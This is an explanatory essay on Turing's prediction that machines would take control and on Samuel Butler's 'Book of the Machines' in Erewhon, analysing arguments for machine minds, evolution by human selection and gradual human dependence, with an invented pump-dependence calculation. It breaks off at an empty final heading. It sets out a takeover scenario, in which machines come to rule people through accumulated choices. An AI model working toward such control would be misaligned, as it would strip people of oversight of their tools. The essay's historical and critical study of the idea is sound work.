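# Samuel Butler's "Book of the Machines" and Turing's prediction that machines would take control

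## Turing's closing sentence and the novel it names

In about 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, gave a lecture in Manchester on whether machines could think. He ended it by predicting that machines would one day take control in the way described in Samuel Butler's comic novel *Erewhon* (1872). Part of the novel is a treatise by an imaginary scholar, who argues that machines are evolving, that people do the selecting, and that the human race will end up as the servant of its own tools. Turing's remark, which relies on this argument without explaining it, is an early forecast by one of the founders of computing that people would lose control of their machines.

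In the last paragraph of the lecture Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, asks his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines are a genuine possibility, and to look at what would follow from building them. He expected great opposition to begin with, unless religious toleration had come a long way since Galileo. Some of it would come from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Turing thought they were probably mistaken about the jobs, though his reason is hardly a comfort: they would have plenty to do in trying to keep their intelligence up to the standard of the machines. (The text in the 2004 edition is longer here, and gives them the further task of "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say".)

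Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that machines would have an advantage over scholars because they would not die and could keep their minds keen by talking to one another. He therefore ended the lecture by predicting that machines would sooner or later take control, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*".

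Turing skips a step when he writes "therefore". Speed, long life and conversation are reasons to think that machines would become cleverer than people, but not, by themselves, that the cleverer party would govern. Turing never describes how a machine would come to hold power over anything, and refers to Butler instead. People who quote the passage often include only the prediction. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, ends the quotation at "take control" on its *Quotes* page, before the novel is mentioned.

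### The lecture and its audience

Turing was thinking of machines that learn. He thought a machine filled with ready-made answers would reveal itself as a machine by making the same sort of mistake over and over again. He therefore proposed to start with a comparatively simple machine and educate it. Because it would have no hands or feet, it would spend its time on chess, Go and possibly bridge, and would converse by typewriter. A schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of its inner workings would teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would keep a chronological list of every statement and move, with indexes for looking things up. Faced with a choice, it would look up similar past situations, what it had done in them and whether the outcome was good or bad, and choose accordingly.

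Turing also wanted a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s that would help to settle the machine's choices. An experimenter could fake the tape at, say, ten places to force the choices that looked best. Ten random binary digits match any given pattern once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries, so roughly one machine in 1,024 with a random tape would develop as far as the one with the faked tape. Turing admitted that the figure could not be exact, since nobody can measure a "degree of development". The machines that he expected to outstrip us would therefore have developed under a teacher and partly by chance.

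Turing, then Reader in Mathematics at Manchester University, gave the lecture to the '51 Society, a discussion club that the BBC had set up in the city. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the text in 1996 with the notice "Reprinted with permission", which suggests that it had been published before.

It is less clear whether the lecture was broadcast. King's College, Cambridge, which holds typescripts of it, lists it in the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/4* as a lecture to the Society and doesn't mention a broadcast. Jack Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, says Turing gave it on a radio discussion programme. These descriptions can both be right, because the Society existed to make radio programmes. Coles and Smith (2006), in *The Fifty-One Society*, found in the BBC's files that a guest opened the subject each week, the members debated it, and the BBC recorded, edited and broadcast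 the discussion. There is also some evidence against a broadcast. Coles and Smith name more than two dozen guests but not Turing, and Copeland titled an earlier edition, in 1999, "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing", in which this text is presumably the lecture. A recording for the radio is still likely, but a transmission date is missing.

Turing cannot have given the lecture before the Society's inaugural meeting on 18 October 1951, and may have given it in 1952. It is therefore separate from "Can Digital Computers Think?", his talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, which Allan Jones (2004) describes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. The two are easy to confuse. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018), which takes the mention of *Erewhon* as a signal of irony, connects that mention to a remark about pigs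 and rats from the May talk.

### Butler

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a clergyman's son whose family expected him to enter the Church. In an 1865 letter to Charles Darwin, one of several that his biographer, Henry Festing Jones (1912), published in *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, he explained how he became a sheep farmer instead. He could not in conscience be ordained, and wanted to study art. His father disapproved so strongly that he gave up the idea and went to New Zealand, where he stayed five years and worked "like a common servant, though on a run of my own", a run being a stretch of grazing land. In 1864 he sold out, correctly expecting prices to fall, then returned to England and took up painting.

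Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in the autumn of 1859, when Butler was on his way to the colony, and he did not see it until 1860 or 1861. By his own account he was then living eighteen miles from the nearest human habitation and three days' ride from a bookshop. He told Darwin that he knew nothing of natural history but that the questions the book raised fascinated him. He wrote a dialogue about it for *The Press*, the Christchurch newspaper. Somebody, Butler believed the Bishop of Wellington, answered with contempt. Butler replied posing as someone else, and criticised his own dialogue to keep up the deception.

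Darwin came across a dialogue on species in a New Zealand newspaper. Without knowing who had written it, he sent it to an editor, hoping it would be reprinted, and praised it for "giving so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. Jones suspected that Butler had written the dialogue and was still looking for proof in 1912. If Jones was right, Butler understood the theory well enough to satisfy Darwin before he began to play with its ideas.

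On 13 June 1863, *The Press* printed a letter from Butler, then twenty-seven, headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed Cellarius. The essay site The Marginalian (2022) credits him with prophesying artificial intelligence in it. The machine chapters of *Erewhon* grew out of this letter. The novel was published anonymously at the end of March 1872, and the first edition sold out in about three weeks. It was his only popular success for decades, and he complained to a friend that his later books had been practically still-born.

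Butler continued to disguise his views. In 1873 he published *The Fair Haven*, an attack on Christianity presented as a defence of it. Darwin, who knew the book's real purpose, wrote to Butler that he would not otherwise have suspected the author was unorthodox. Readers therefore can't assume that an argument in Butler's work is one he held himself.

### The country without machines

*Erewhon*, whose title is nearly "nowhere" backwards, takes the form of a traveller's memoir. The narrator will not name the colony he went to, for fear that someone richer will get to his discovery first, and he admits he published the story to raise money. At twenty-two he finds work on a remote sheep station, where he spends his days on a mountain watching about eight hundred ewes. Butler based this landscape on the Upper Rangitata district, where he had written the 1863 letter. Nobody has explored the country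 beyond the second mountain range, and the narrator sets out in the hope of finding grazing land there.

The narrator finds a handsome and orderly people whose customs reverse English ones. Their courts try a man for having consumption, and a respectable embezzler can expect sympathy and a course of treatment. Most of the satire is of this kind, and most of the book has nothing to do with machinery. But soon after the narrator arrives, the authorities discover his watch, and it upsets them badly. In the town museum he sees rusted fragments of steam engines kept as relics. The Erewhonians once had machines more advanced than any in Europe, but they destroyed them centuries ago.

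They did so because a scholar's treatise had convinced them that machines were destined to replace mankind. The narrator obtains a copy at the Colleges of Unreason, the Erewhonian university, and his translation of parts of it forms the Book of the Machines, chapters 23 to 25 of the novel. The story then returns to other matters, and the narrator escapes and goes back to England.

The reader therefore gets the argument at third hand. Butler invented both the treatise writer who makes it and the narrator who translates it, leaving out what he finds too long or too obscure. The treatise writer is serious and his countrymen believe him, but that is not evidence that Butler agreed with him.

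### Selection, with and without a purpose

The treatise writer's case borrows from Darwin. Animals of one kind differ from each other and pass on many of these differences to their young. More are born than can survive. Those whose inherited traits help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring than the rest, so the helpful traits become more common from one generation to the next. Darwin called this process natural selection, and it happens without anyone intending it.

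The advantages can be small. Suppose animals with a certain trait leave eleven offspring for every ten left by the others, and offspring take after their parents. The ratio of animals with the trait to those without it then grows by a tenth each generation, and a trait that starts in one animal in a hundred will be present in half of them after about 48 generations. The arithmetic is the same whether the difference in offspring is due to a hard winter or a shepherd's choices.

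Darwin opened the *Origin* with farm animals and domestic pigeons because his readers knew what breeders could achieve by choosing which animals to mate. A shepherd who wants heavier fleeces keeps the lambs of his woolliest ewes, and over the years the flock grows woollier. The trait spreads because the shepherd selects for it, even if it does the sheep no good.

Most animal owners have no such plan, but Darwin thought their effect was more important to his argument. He observed that a man who keeps pointers naturally tries to get good dogs and then breeds from the best of his own, neither wishing nor expecting to alter the breed. If enough people do this for long enough, the breed changes anyway. Darwin called this unconscious selection. One of his examples was two English flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had both bred from the same original stock for more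 than fifty years without mixing in any other blood. Neither wanted a new kind of sheep, but the two flocks came to look like different varieties.

"Human selection" is a convenient name for both planned and unplanned selection by people. The unplanned kind matters most for Butler, since it allows a long series of sensible, short-sighted choices to add up to something that none of the choosers intended. Sheep farmers could watch this happen. Applying the idea to machines requires explaining what takes the place of birth and inheritance, and what makes people keep a machine and build more like it, and the treatise writer attempts both.

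Turing mentioned none of this. He may have wanted only the idea of machines ruling people, in which case any story about rebellious machinery would have served. Or he may also have meant the way it comes about, with people causing the takeover themselves by repeatedly choosing the more useful machine. The word "way" suggests the second reading, but the paragraph around it does not entirely fit, because Turing's machines "would not take long" and the treatise writer's need many generations of human owners. The machines in the story also never take control, because the Erewhonians smash them first. The takeover in *Erewhon* is only a forecast, made by a fictional scholar to a public that acted on it, and it is unclear how much of that forecast Turing meant his listeners to have in mind.

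## Butler's argument that machines could come to have minds

The treatise writer was a professor of hypothetics, the main subject at the Colleges of Unreason, in which students practise answering questions about impossible situations. He opens his attack on machinery by asking whether a machine could ever have a mind, which sounds like one of these questions. Most of his answer is in the first of the three chapters, which shares the treatise's title, *The Book of the Machines*, and the rest is in the last, *The Machines*.

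The treatise writer asks his readers to picture the earth before life, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, and someone looking at it who knows no physical science. That observer would have wrongly said that nothing conscious could ever come from such a cinder. The writer infers that a new kind of consciousness may still arise, even though nobody can see a sign of it now.

Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, calls this argument heresy by modern scientific standards because it denies that nature works in the same way at all times. That seems too harsh, since nothing in the story requires the laws of nature to change. The observer goes wrong because he knows no science, and in chapter 25 the treatise writer insists that like causes always have like results. A better objection is that ignorance proves very little. Someone who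 doesn't know what a cinder can do has no grounds for ruling out minds in clouds or rivers either, so the treatise writer still has to show why machines deserve special attention.

Butler does not claim that machines will think as people do. He notes that consciousness came late, after plants that acted and reproduced without any apparent trace of it. Another phase of mind might follow, as different from an animal's as an animal's is from a vegetable's, and human experience would not help us imagine it. In chapter 25 he pictures an early plant reflecting on the first animals. It would have thought itself very shrewd if it had guessed that animals would one day become real vegetables. People who expect machines either to become something like us or to stay lifeless make the same mistake. This answers the objection that an engine will never feel as we feel, but it also leaves us no way of recognising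 the new mind if it came.

The treatise writer thinks consciousness may be starting in the most advanced machines, and their present dullness does not reassure him. "A mollusc has not much consciousness", he remarks, yet more conscious creatures came later. He is more impressed by how fast machines have developed. If conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, the last thousand years are one part in 20,000 of that time, or about four seconds in a day. Yet in those thousand years machines have made great strides, while animals and plants have hardly changed, and the world may last another twenty million years. But the mollusc is an awkward example for him, because many molluscs, such as oysters and clams, are still dull. The present dullness of machines therefore does not show whether they will develop minds.

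### The potato and the dilemma

He next argues that there is no clear boundary between conscious and mechanical action. An insect-eating plant closes its petals on a fly but ignores a raindrop or a piece of stick. It has no eyes, ears or brain, but it looks after its own interests as well as if it had. If we call this mechanical, the plant might say the same of a man who kills and eats a sheep. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window, using any earth it finds on the way. The treatise writer calls this "low cunning", and suggests that we deny feelings to potatoes and oysters mainly because they make no noise when we boil or open them. Butler adds to the deliberate comedy with a footnote in which the narrator admits that the root was not strictly a potato, but a plant closely enough related that he ventured to call it one.

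The treatise writer considers the objection that light and heat act on the potato only chemically, and asks whether human sensation is any different. He suggests that our most spiritual feelings may be disturbances in a long series of levers, from some too small for any microscope up to the human arm and the tools it uses. If so, we should ask what levers a man consists of and how much weight will tip them, rather than what his temperament is. He expects that a single hair under a strong microscope will one day show whether it is safe to insult its owner. The narrator then gives up translating, and when he can follow the text again, its author "had changed his ground".

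The strongest argument in the chapter is a new one, a dilemma about consciousness. If the supposedly mechanical actions of plants contain more consciousness than people have allowed, then many actions of the higher machines, which are mechanical in the same sense, contain the germs of consciousness too. If plants and crystals have no consciousness, and the theory of evolution is true, then human beings descended from things with no consciousness at all. Unconscious things have therefore had conscious descendants at least once, and there is no reason in advance to think it improbable that today's machines will too. The treatise writer admits one apparent obstacle, that machines have no reproductive system, and promises to remove it in the next chapter.

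Panpsychism is the view that all matter has an element of consciousness. Holbo (2018), in *Panpsychism, Erewhon Edition*, was surprised to find what are in effect arguments for it in the novel, and Danta (2021), in *Panpsychism and speculative evolutionary aesthetics*, holds that Butler used it to speculate that machines might one day become conscious. Butler later came to hold something like this view. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, quotes him saying that every atom can feel and remember in a humble way. But the treatise writer's argument doesn't depend on panpsychism, which is only one side of his dilemma. A reader who rejects conscious potatoes as ridiculous must accept the other side, that minds can come from things without minds.

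One commenter on Holbo's post objected that "you can't just Sorites your way" to panpsychism. The sorites is the ancient puzzle of the heap. Nobody can say which grain turns a few grains into a heap, but it does not follow that one grain is a heap. The objection is fair against the passage where the treatise writer asks who can draw the line between the conscious and the unconscious, and declares that an eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup. It doesn't affect the dilemma, which works equally well whether that line is blurred or sharp.

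The dilemma is more open to attack on the word "descended". Our unconscious ancestors were alive, and consciousness may depend on something in living bodies that no engine has, however many generations of engines there are. Atmore describes two ways for materialists to resist the idea of conscious machines. They can argue that consciousness depends on matter but is somehow distinct from it, or that the physical processes behind it are not deterministic, so no circuit could reproduce them. The treatise writer's only defence against either is the passage about levers, which is a series of questions. But he has claimed very little. Anyone who says that conscious machines are impossible has to explain what difference flesh makes, while he only has to show that they are possible.

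### From possible to dangerous

That machines with minds are "not improbable in advance" is a poor reason to destroy a country's engines. The treatise writer says he fears no existing machine. He compares the machines of his day to the early saurians, as prototypes of something yet to come, and even expects the largest to shrink, as clocks gave rise to watches. He admits that the advanced machines he wants to destroy are "in themselves harmless", but he fears the speed at which they are turning into something else and wants people to stop the change while they still can.

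This precautionary argument would be good if machines were quickly becoming more conscious. But the treatise writer has only seen them get better at their work, and he assumes that mind will come with better organisation. If plants have no consciousness, they are evidence against that assumption, since they have evolved for a very long time and become highly organised without acquiring any. Precaution can also do great harm, since the narrator learns that the civil war over the ban on machines was said to have halved the population. It is hard to justify that by a distant danger of unknown probability.

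The treatise writer also argues that conscious machines would be a threat, because people will not keep up with them and nobody could trust them. He allows that children may some day learn the differential calculus from their nurses, or do sums as soon as they are born, but he thinks this improbable and sees no other growth in human powers that would offset what is in store for machines. To those who expect man's moral influence to govern the machines, he answers that it will never be safe to place much trust in "the moral sense of any machine". Neither argument depends on whether machines have experiences, and a machine with no moral sense would worry him as much as one with a bad one.

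In the end he turns out to have another motive. He would object to machines surpassing human beings even if the machines were kind to them, because the idea horrifies him. He says it horrifies him as much as the idea that his remotest ancestors were anything other than human, and that he would lose all self-respect if he believed this of a single ancestor a million years ago. Yet half of his dilemma relies on our having evolved from things that were not even conscious, so he cannot keep both the dilemma and his refusal to believe in nonhuman ancestors. A reader who accepts the dilemma has already accepted that our ancestors were surpassed, which is the kind of change he cannot bear to imagine happening to us.

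### The engine driver

Some of the treatise writer's friends grant that a steam engine has its own strength but deny that it has its own will. He replies that nothing has a will of its own. A man, he says, is the product of all the forces that have acted on him, before birth and since, and at each moment he does the only thing he could do. People think otherwise because they never know all the forces. If we knew the past and present completely, we would see the future as plainly as the past. Atmore traces this idea to the French physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate everything to come.

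One objection is that fire always burns dry shavings but a frightened coward does not always run. The treatise writer answers by imagining two identical cowards frightened in exactly the same way, a thousand years apart. Few people would expect one to run and the other to stay. The writer concludes that human conduct looks irregular only because no two people or situations are ever identical.

He then compares an engine with its driver. An engine on rails with its steam up cannot help going, whereas the driver seems free to stop it whenever he likes. But he stops only at places other people have chosen, or when something on the line forces him to. He obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, and he would stop driving if they gave him too little, as the engine stops without enough coal. If he halts the train on a whim, somebody has miscalculated the man or his motives, just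 as an engine may break down from a hidden flaw. The treatise writer then asks whether the people who drive the driver are any freer, but the narrator omits the answer as too obscure.

The treatise writer concludes only that an engine's regular behavior does not prove that it lacks life, or at least the germs of life. This follows, but it just removes an objection, because lifeless things such as falling stones behave regularly too. The comparison makes the driver seem more mechanical but gives no reason to think the engine has a mind like his, and the treatise writer concedes that the man is conscious of his wants while the engine does not seem to be. He calls this difference temporary and refers back to what he has already said about consciousness, so his argument again depends entirely on the dilemma. Atmore also finds a contradiction with chapter 24, where neglected machines turn churlish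 and refuse to work as if by choice. The contradiction is mild, since the treatise writer explains a driver's whim and an engine's breakdown in the same way.

He does not think any of this threatens morality. Nobody would sow a field or throw water on a burning house without trusting that like causes have like effects, and he expects those who are surest of it to work hardest, because their certainty is itself one of the forces that act on them. Butler seems to have shared at least part of this view. The novel's epigraph is a free paraphrase of Aristotle, to the effect that there is no action except on a balance of considerations. When some readers took the book to deny that people are responsible for what they do, he protested in the preface to the second edition that anyone who denied this responsibility was "an enemy who deserves no quarter".

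### What machines still lack

The treatise writer concludes that a man's life differs from a machine's mostly in degree, though he grants that there are also differences in kind, which he doesn't name. He says an animal can cope with more emergencies than a machine can. A machine has superhuman strength and accuracy at its own task, but it "shows badly in a dilemma". When something disturbs its normal action, it may go from bad to worse, which he compares to a lunatic in a frenzy.

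The treatise writer answers that machines are in their infancy, "mere skeletons without muscles and flesh". An oyster is prepared only for the emergencies likely to happen to an oyster, and human beings too come to harm every day because they fail to adapt. The steam engine already oils itself, signals its needs to the people who tend it, and controls its own speed through the governor, a device that reduces the supply of steam when the engine runs too fast. Each such improvement lets the engine handle one more emergency, and people keep the improvements. He asks his readers to imagine a hundred thousand years of this. The argument is stronger than the one about the mollusc because he can identify what is increasing, which is the ability to deal with the unexpected. But he gives no reason to think that an engine with a governor feels more than one without.

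### How much of the takeover needs conscious machines

Very little of the treatise writer's case against machines depends on their having minds. The writer argues that people have multiplied by relying on steam, so suddenly taking it away would not return them to their former state. There would be too many of them, as if the population had doubled with no more food to go round, and a time of anarchy would follow. The writer concludes that people must choose between great suffering now and gradual displacement later. This argument concerns human numbers, food and habits, and would hold even if engines were as unconscious as ploughs. Atmore quotes an even starker claim from chapter 24, that mankind would be extinct in six weeks without machines, which also does not concern what machines feel.

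Even the passage about machines talking to one another concerns what they can do. When one locomotive whistles and another backs away, the driver hears the whistle. The treatise writer expects that machines will one day hear for themselves, making the driver's ears unnecessary. Atmore reads this as an argument for machine consciousness, on the ground that we can hardly separate consciousness from communication. But a locomotive that responds to the signal would hurt the driver whether or not it is aware of anything.

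Butler's 1863 letter did not use the argument that machines could come to have minds. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) describe the letter's machines as rising through their growing power to regulate themselves, and as better than people partly because feelings do not hold them back. Another commenter on Holbo's post suggested that, in hindsight, self-reproducing machines look more dangerous than conscious ones.

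Whether machines are conscious affects how much people should mind them taking control. The treatise writer reports that some would accept this change because they think people will be better off as the machines' domestic animals, and that it would be absurd to envy benefactors merely because they gain more than we do. This assumes that the machines can gain something. If they feel nothing, mankind will have given up its position without making anyone else better off.

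## How machines evolve by human choice in Butler's account

Engines do not mate or fight each other for food, so the treatise writer still has to explain how they could evolve. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, none of which requires living matter. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use these conditions in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) to judge modern claims about evolving machines. Butler wrote before Lewontin, but he covers all three conditions, partly in the 1863 letter and partly in the novel, and in each case people do what nature does for animals.

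### Invention, choice and copying

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler begins with the simplest tools: the lever, wedge, inclined plane, screw and pulley. He treats the lever as the ancestor of them all and compares it with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. He would like somebody to sort machines into genera, species and varieties and trace the links between them, but says he knows too little about natural history or machinery to do it himself.

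New kinds of machine come from inventors. Butler says that people make machines more beautiful and delicate every day, and supply the contrivances, such as the governor on a steam engine, that let them regulate themselves. He does not ask how this differs from variation in animals, but the difference is large. An inventor makes a change because he expects it to help, whereas a lamb isn't born woollier because the shepherd wants wool. This omission doesn't harm the basic argument, because Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from.

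Butler writes that among machines "subservience to the use of man" has played the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People keep and copy the machines that serve them and abandon the others. In a footnote he calls this "the human selection" and says that it acts more promptly than natural selection but less surely. He adds, "Man may make mistakes; in the long run nature never does so." This claim about nature is wrong, or at least empty, because natural selection has no aim to miss and most of the species it produced have died out.

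Butler's example is the watch, which he describes as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. The change happened without anyone planning it, as one buyer after another wanted a timekeeper he could carry and makers supplied them. Butler thought that clocks might become extinct once everyone had a watch, but people still hang clocks on walls and build them into towers. His own theory should have led him to expect this, since human selection keeps whatever still has a use.

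Butler's evidence for inheritance in machines is the tobacco pipe. Many pipes had a small knob under the bowl that did nothing. Butler says that early pipes had a broad, flat foot there, so that a smoker could rest the bowl on the table without marking it. The foot later shrank to a knob, which he compares to the useless organs that show what an animal's ancestors were like. He used the pipe again in *Erewhon*, where the man who lent the narrator the treatise examines the narrator's pipe, works out the history of the knob with delight, and expects it to become an ornamental leaf or scroll, or to vanish.

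The pipe example is a joke, but it is also good evidence of descent. The knob survived after it stopped being useful because makers copied older pipes instead of designing each one afresh to suit the smoker. Butler attributes its shrinking to "use and disuse", the idea, which Darwin also accepted, that an organ grows with exercise and shrinks without it. A pipe can't exercise its parts, so this can only mean that makers stopped taking trouble over a part nobody needed. Butler adds that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because people remove them faster, and so concedes that machines inherit less faithfully.

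### Reproduction through human hands

In the letter Butler contradicts himself about whether machines will ever breed unaided. He says that delivering their young "will remain always in our hands", and a few lines later that they may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people have an interest in giving them some. He jokes that people would like nothing better than a fertile union between two steam engines. More seriously, he points out that machines already make machines. Taylor and Dorin found the same observation in an earlier work, the 1844 novel *Coningsby* by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, where the narrator calls it "the mystery of mysteries".

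The treatise writer also has to show, as he promised, that machines only appear to lack a reproductive system. In chapter 24 he argues that anything that systematically produces new machines is a reproductive system, and that nearly all machines come from other machines. He answers the objection that people make them do it by pointing out that red clover cannot set seed without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover does not reproduce. He says the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and people can be part of the machines' system in the same way.

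Another objection is that machines do not produce their own kind. Thimbles, for example, are made by machinery and not by other thimbles. The treatise writer answers that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either, but an egg that becomes a caterpillar. He adds that most ants and bees never breed, and that likewise only some kinds of machine may be fertile while the rest do other work. He thinks we should regard a complicated machine as "a city or society" rather than a single creature. Each part is bred by machines that make only that part, and putting the parts together is another department of the same reproductive system.

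Taylor and Dorin call this collective reproduction, which is a fair description of industry. A foundry, a lathe and a rolling mill can together make the parts of an engine, and also of another lathe and mill. But the comparison with animals obscures the fact that an animal carries the pattern for its offspring in its own body, while the pattern for an engine is in drawings, moulds and the heads of workmen. Machines can still evolve, because Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents. But whoever has an engine's drawings can change them, which is not possible with the pattern inside a clover plant.

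The bee also supports the argument in a way the treatise writer doesn't mention. It visits the clover to feed, without caring whether there will be clover next year. Manufacturers similarly build engines for money, without concern for the future of engines as a race. The comparison fails because manufacturers, unlike bees, can find out what they are taking part in and stop, as the Erewhonians did.

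Two evolutionary biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, have suggested an even closer union than that of clover and bee. They argue that people and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", like the two microbes whose fusion gave rise to complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. The institute calls the idea speculative. In Butler's account, by contrast, people and machines remain separate races, and the machines end up keeping the people.

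### Struggle by proxy

Machines cannot struggle for survival as animals do, but the treatise writer says they have got people to do it for them by exploiting "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Anyone who fails to encourage the good machines and destroy the bad ones falls behind his competitors, suffers for it and may die.

Suppose two men own cotton mills and one of them buys a better engine. He can sell his cloth for less, and the other loses customers until he buys the same engine or closes. Either way, the old engine goes out of use, as if the two engines had fought and the weaker had died. Even an owner who dislikes the new engine, or worries about where engines are leading, has to buy it to stay in business. Taylor and Dorin describe this as people and machines evolving together under the pressure of the market.

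The treatise writer talks as if the machines were cunning, which adds nothing to his argument. Boudry and Friederich discuss the same way of talking in biology, where one could say that the genes of cocker spaniels trick breeders into copying them by producing irresistible puppies. They consider this misleading, though not strictly wrong, because the breeders' taste already explains the floppy ears. Competition between mill owners likewise explains why better engines spread, without assuming that the engines want to.

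Competition also gives the process its direction. The treatise writer says that people spend enormous labour on making machines reproduce better and better, and that "there seem no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" if each generation passes them to the next. Later chapters use this argument to predict that people will become servants of machines, but it is not obvious why choosing better machines would do more than improve them.

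### How useful choices can add up to an outcome nobody chose

Animal breeders know one way this can happen. Traits are often linked, so a breeder who selects for one gets another with it. Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that blue-eyed cats are deaf, which is often true of white ones. Someone who breeds white cats for their blue eyes will therefore get many deaf kittens without wanting any.

The following illustration is not Butler's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose mine owners buy steam pumps that differ in usefulness and in the dependence they create, meaning how badly off the mine would be if the pump stopped. A better pump lets the miners dig deeper, and a deeper mine floods worse when the pump fails, so usefulness and dependence tend to rise together. The owners choose pumps only for their usefulness. Makers copy the pumps that sell, with small changes, and each round of copying is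 a generation.

Geneticists have a standard equation for this situation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average over one generation. The covariance matrix G gives the amount of inherited variation in each trait (its variance) and how far the two traits vary together (their covariance). The selection gradients in β measure how steeply the number of copies rises with one trait when the other stays the same.

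Measure both traits in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1, and let their covariance be 0.4. Set the selection gradient for usefulness at 0.5, so that a pump one standard deviation more useful than average, but no different in dependence, leaves half as many copies again as the average pump. Nobody selects for or against dependence, so its gradient is 0. The changes in one generation are then:

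Usefulness: (1 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.5

Dependence: (0.4 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 0.2

After 20 generations, average dependence has risen by 4 standard deviations, though no mine owner ever chose this increase. If the original pumps followed a bell curve, only about one in 30,000 of them made its owner as dependent as the average pump now does.

Now suppose the owners begin to mind this dependence, and a pump that creates more of it sells slightly worse than an equally useful one that creates less. The selection gradient for dependence then becomes negative.

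| Selection on dependence | Rise in dependence per generation | Rise in dependence after 20 generations | Rise in usefulness per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.46 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

Mild reluctance among the owners only slows the rise in dependence. To stop it, they must select against dependence 40 per cent as strongly as they select for usefulness, which reduces progress in usefulness by 16 per cent. An owner who does this alone will charge more for coal than his neighbours and hardly change the average pump. This is another example of the treatise writer's struggle by proxy, and it suggests that any correction would have to bind all the owners, as a law or an insurer's rule would.

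The equation assumes that variances and covariance stay the same for 20 generations, which is unlikely in real pumps. The result also depends on the sign of the covariance. If it were zero, dependence would stay the same, and if it were negative, choosing useful machines would make people less dependent, as when a bicycle frees its rider from the railway timetable. The treatise writer's forecast relies on the most useful machines also being the hardest to do without, but he never asks whether they are. There is some reason to think they often are, since people miss a useful thing more than a useless one when it breaks, but this has to be shown for each kind of machine.

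### Designers can look ahead and borrow

Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. They think the most important dimension for technology is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, so they can make larger leaps than natural selection usually does, or even design something from scratch. Aircraft, for example, developed partly by trial and error and partly through an understanding of aerodynamics.

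This is a serious objection to Butler's analogy. In the illustration, an engineer who saw the danger could install a second pump or drain the mine through a tunnel into the valley. Either would weaken the link between usefulness and dependence, so the owners would no longer have to accept one to get the other. A breeder of blue-eyed cats has no remedy that simple. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and each mine owner looks ahead mainly for his own mine. He may buy a spare pump without asking what would happen if every mine in the country ran short of coal for its pumps in the same week. Boudry and Friederich grant that competition between companies can produce results that no company intended.

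A new machine may also descend from a dozen old ones, because companies take ideas from their competitors. In the most Darwinian cases, individuals inherit only from their parents, and lines of descent branch without rejoining. Genes also pass between unrelated organisms, especially bacteria, but Boudry and Friederich say that the more a population shares in this way, the weaker natural selection is within it. Butler's plan to sort machines into genera and species would be hard to carry out, because a modern ship has ancestors among kettles, clocks and looms.

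Mixed ancestry is less of a problem for Butler's theory of human selection, because owners can choose the more useful machine whatever its ancestry. Borrowing can also separate traits that happened to occur together, as when a pipe maker copies the shape of the bowl and leaves out the knob. It cannot separate traits when one causes the other, as a deeper mine causes worse flooding.

### Later versions of the idea

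Taylor and Dorin trace the idea of evolving machines from Butler to the 1950s. Many of the later writers left out the human role. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, gave a talk to a Cambridge debating society about a machine that could learn. Its brain consisted of wheels joined by bands, and a band tightened whenever two wheels moved at the same time. Marshall imagined that such a machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection "would thus be in full operation" without customers or competing owners to choose among the machines. The talk was not published until 1994.

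In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), machines outgrow their need for human servicing and design their own offspring. Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) has killer robots so dangerous that their designers leave them to reproduce by themselves. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is unusual in centring its plot on control of reproduction. The robots can do nearly all the factory's work but cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula, which their makers keep in a safe. Taylor and Dorin found no other writer in the period who seriously considered whether people could control the robots' reproduction. Laurence Manning comes closest to Butler. In his *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), stranded alien robots laugh at humans for believing they are masters of their machines. One remarks, "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

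### AI as a wild or a domestic species

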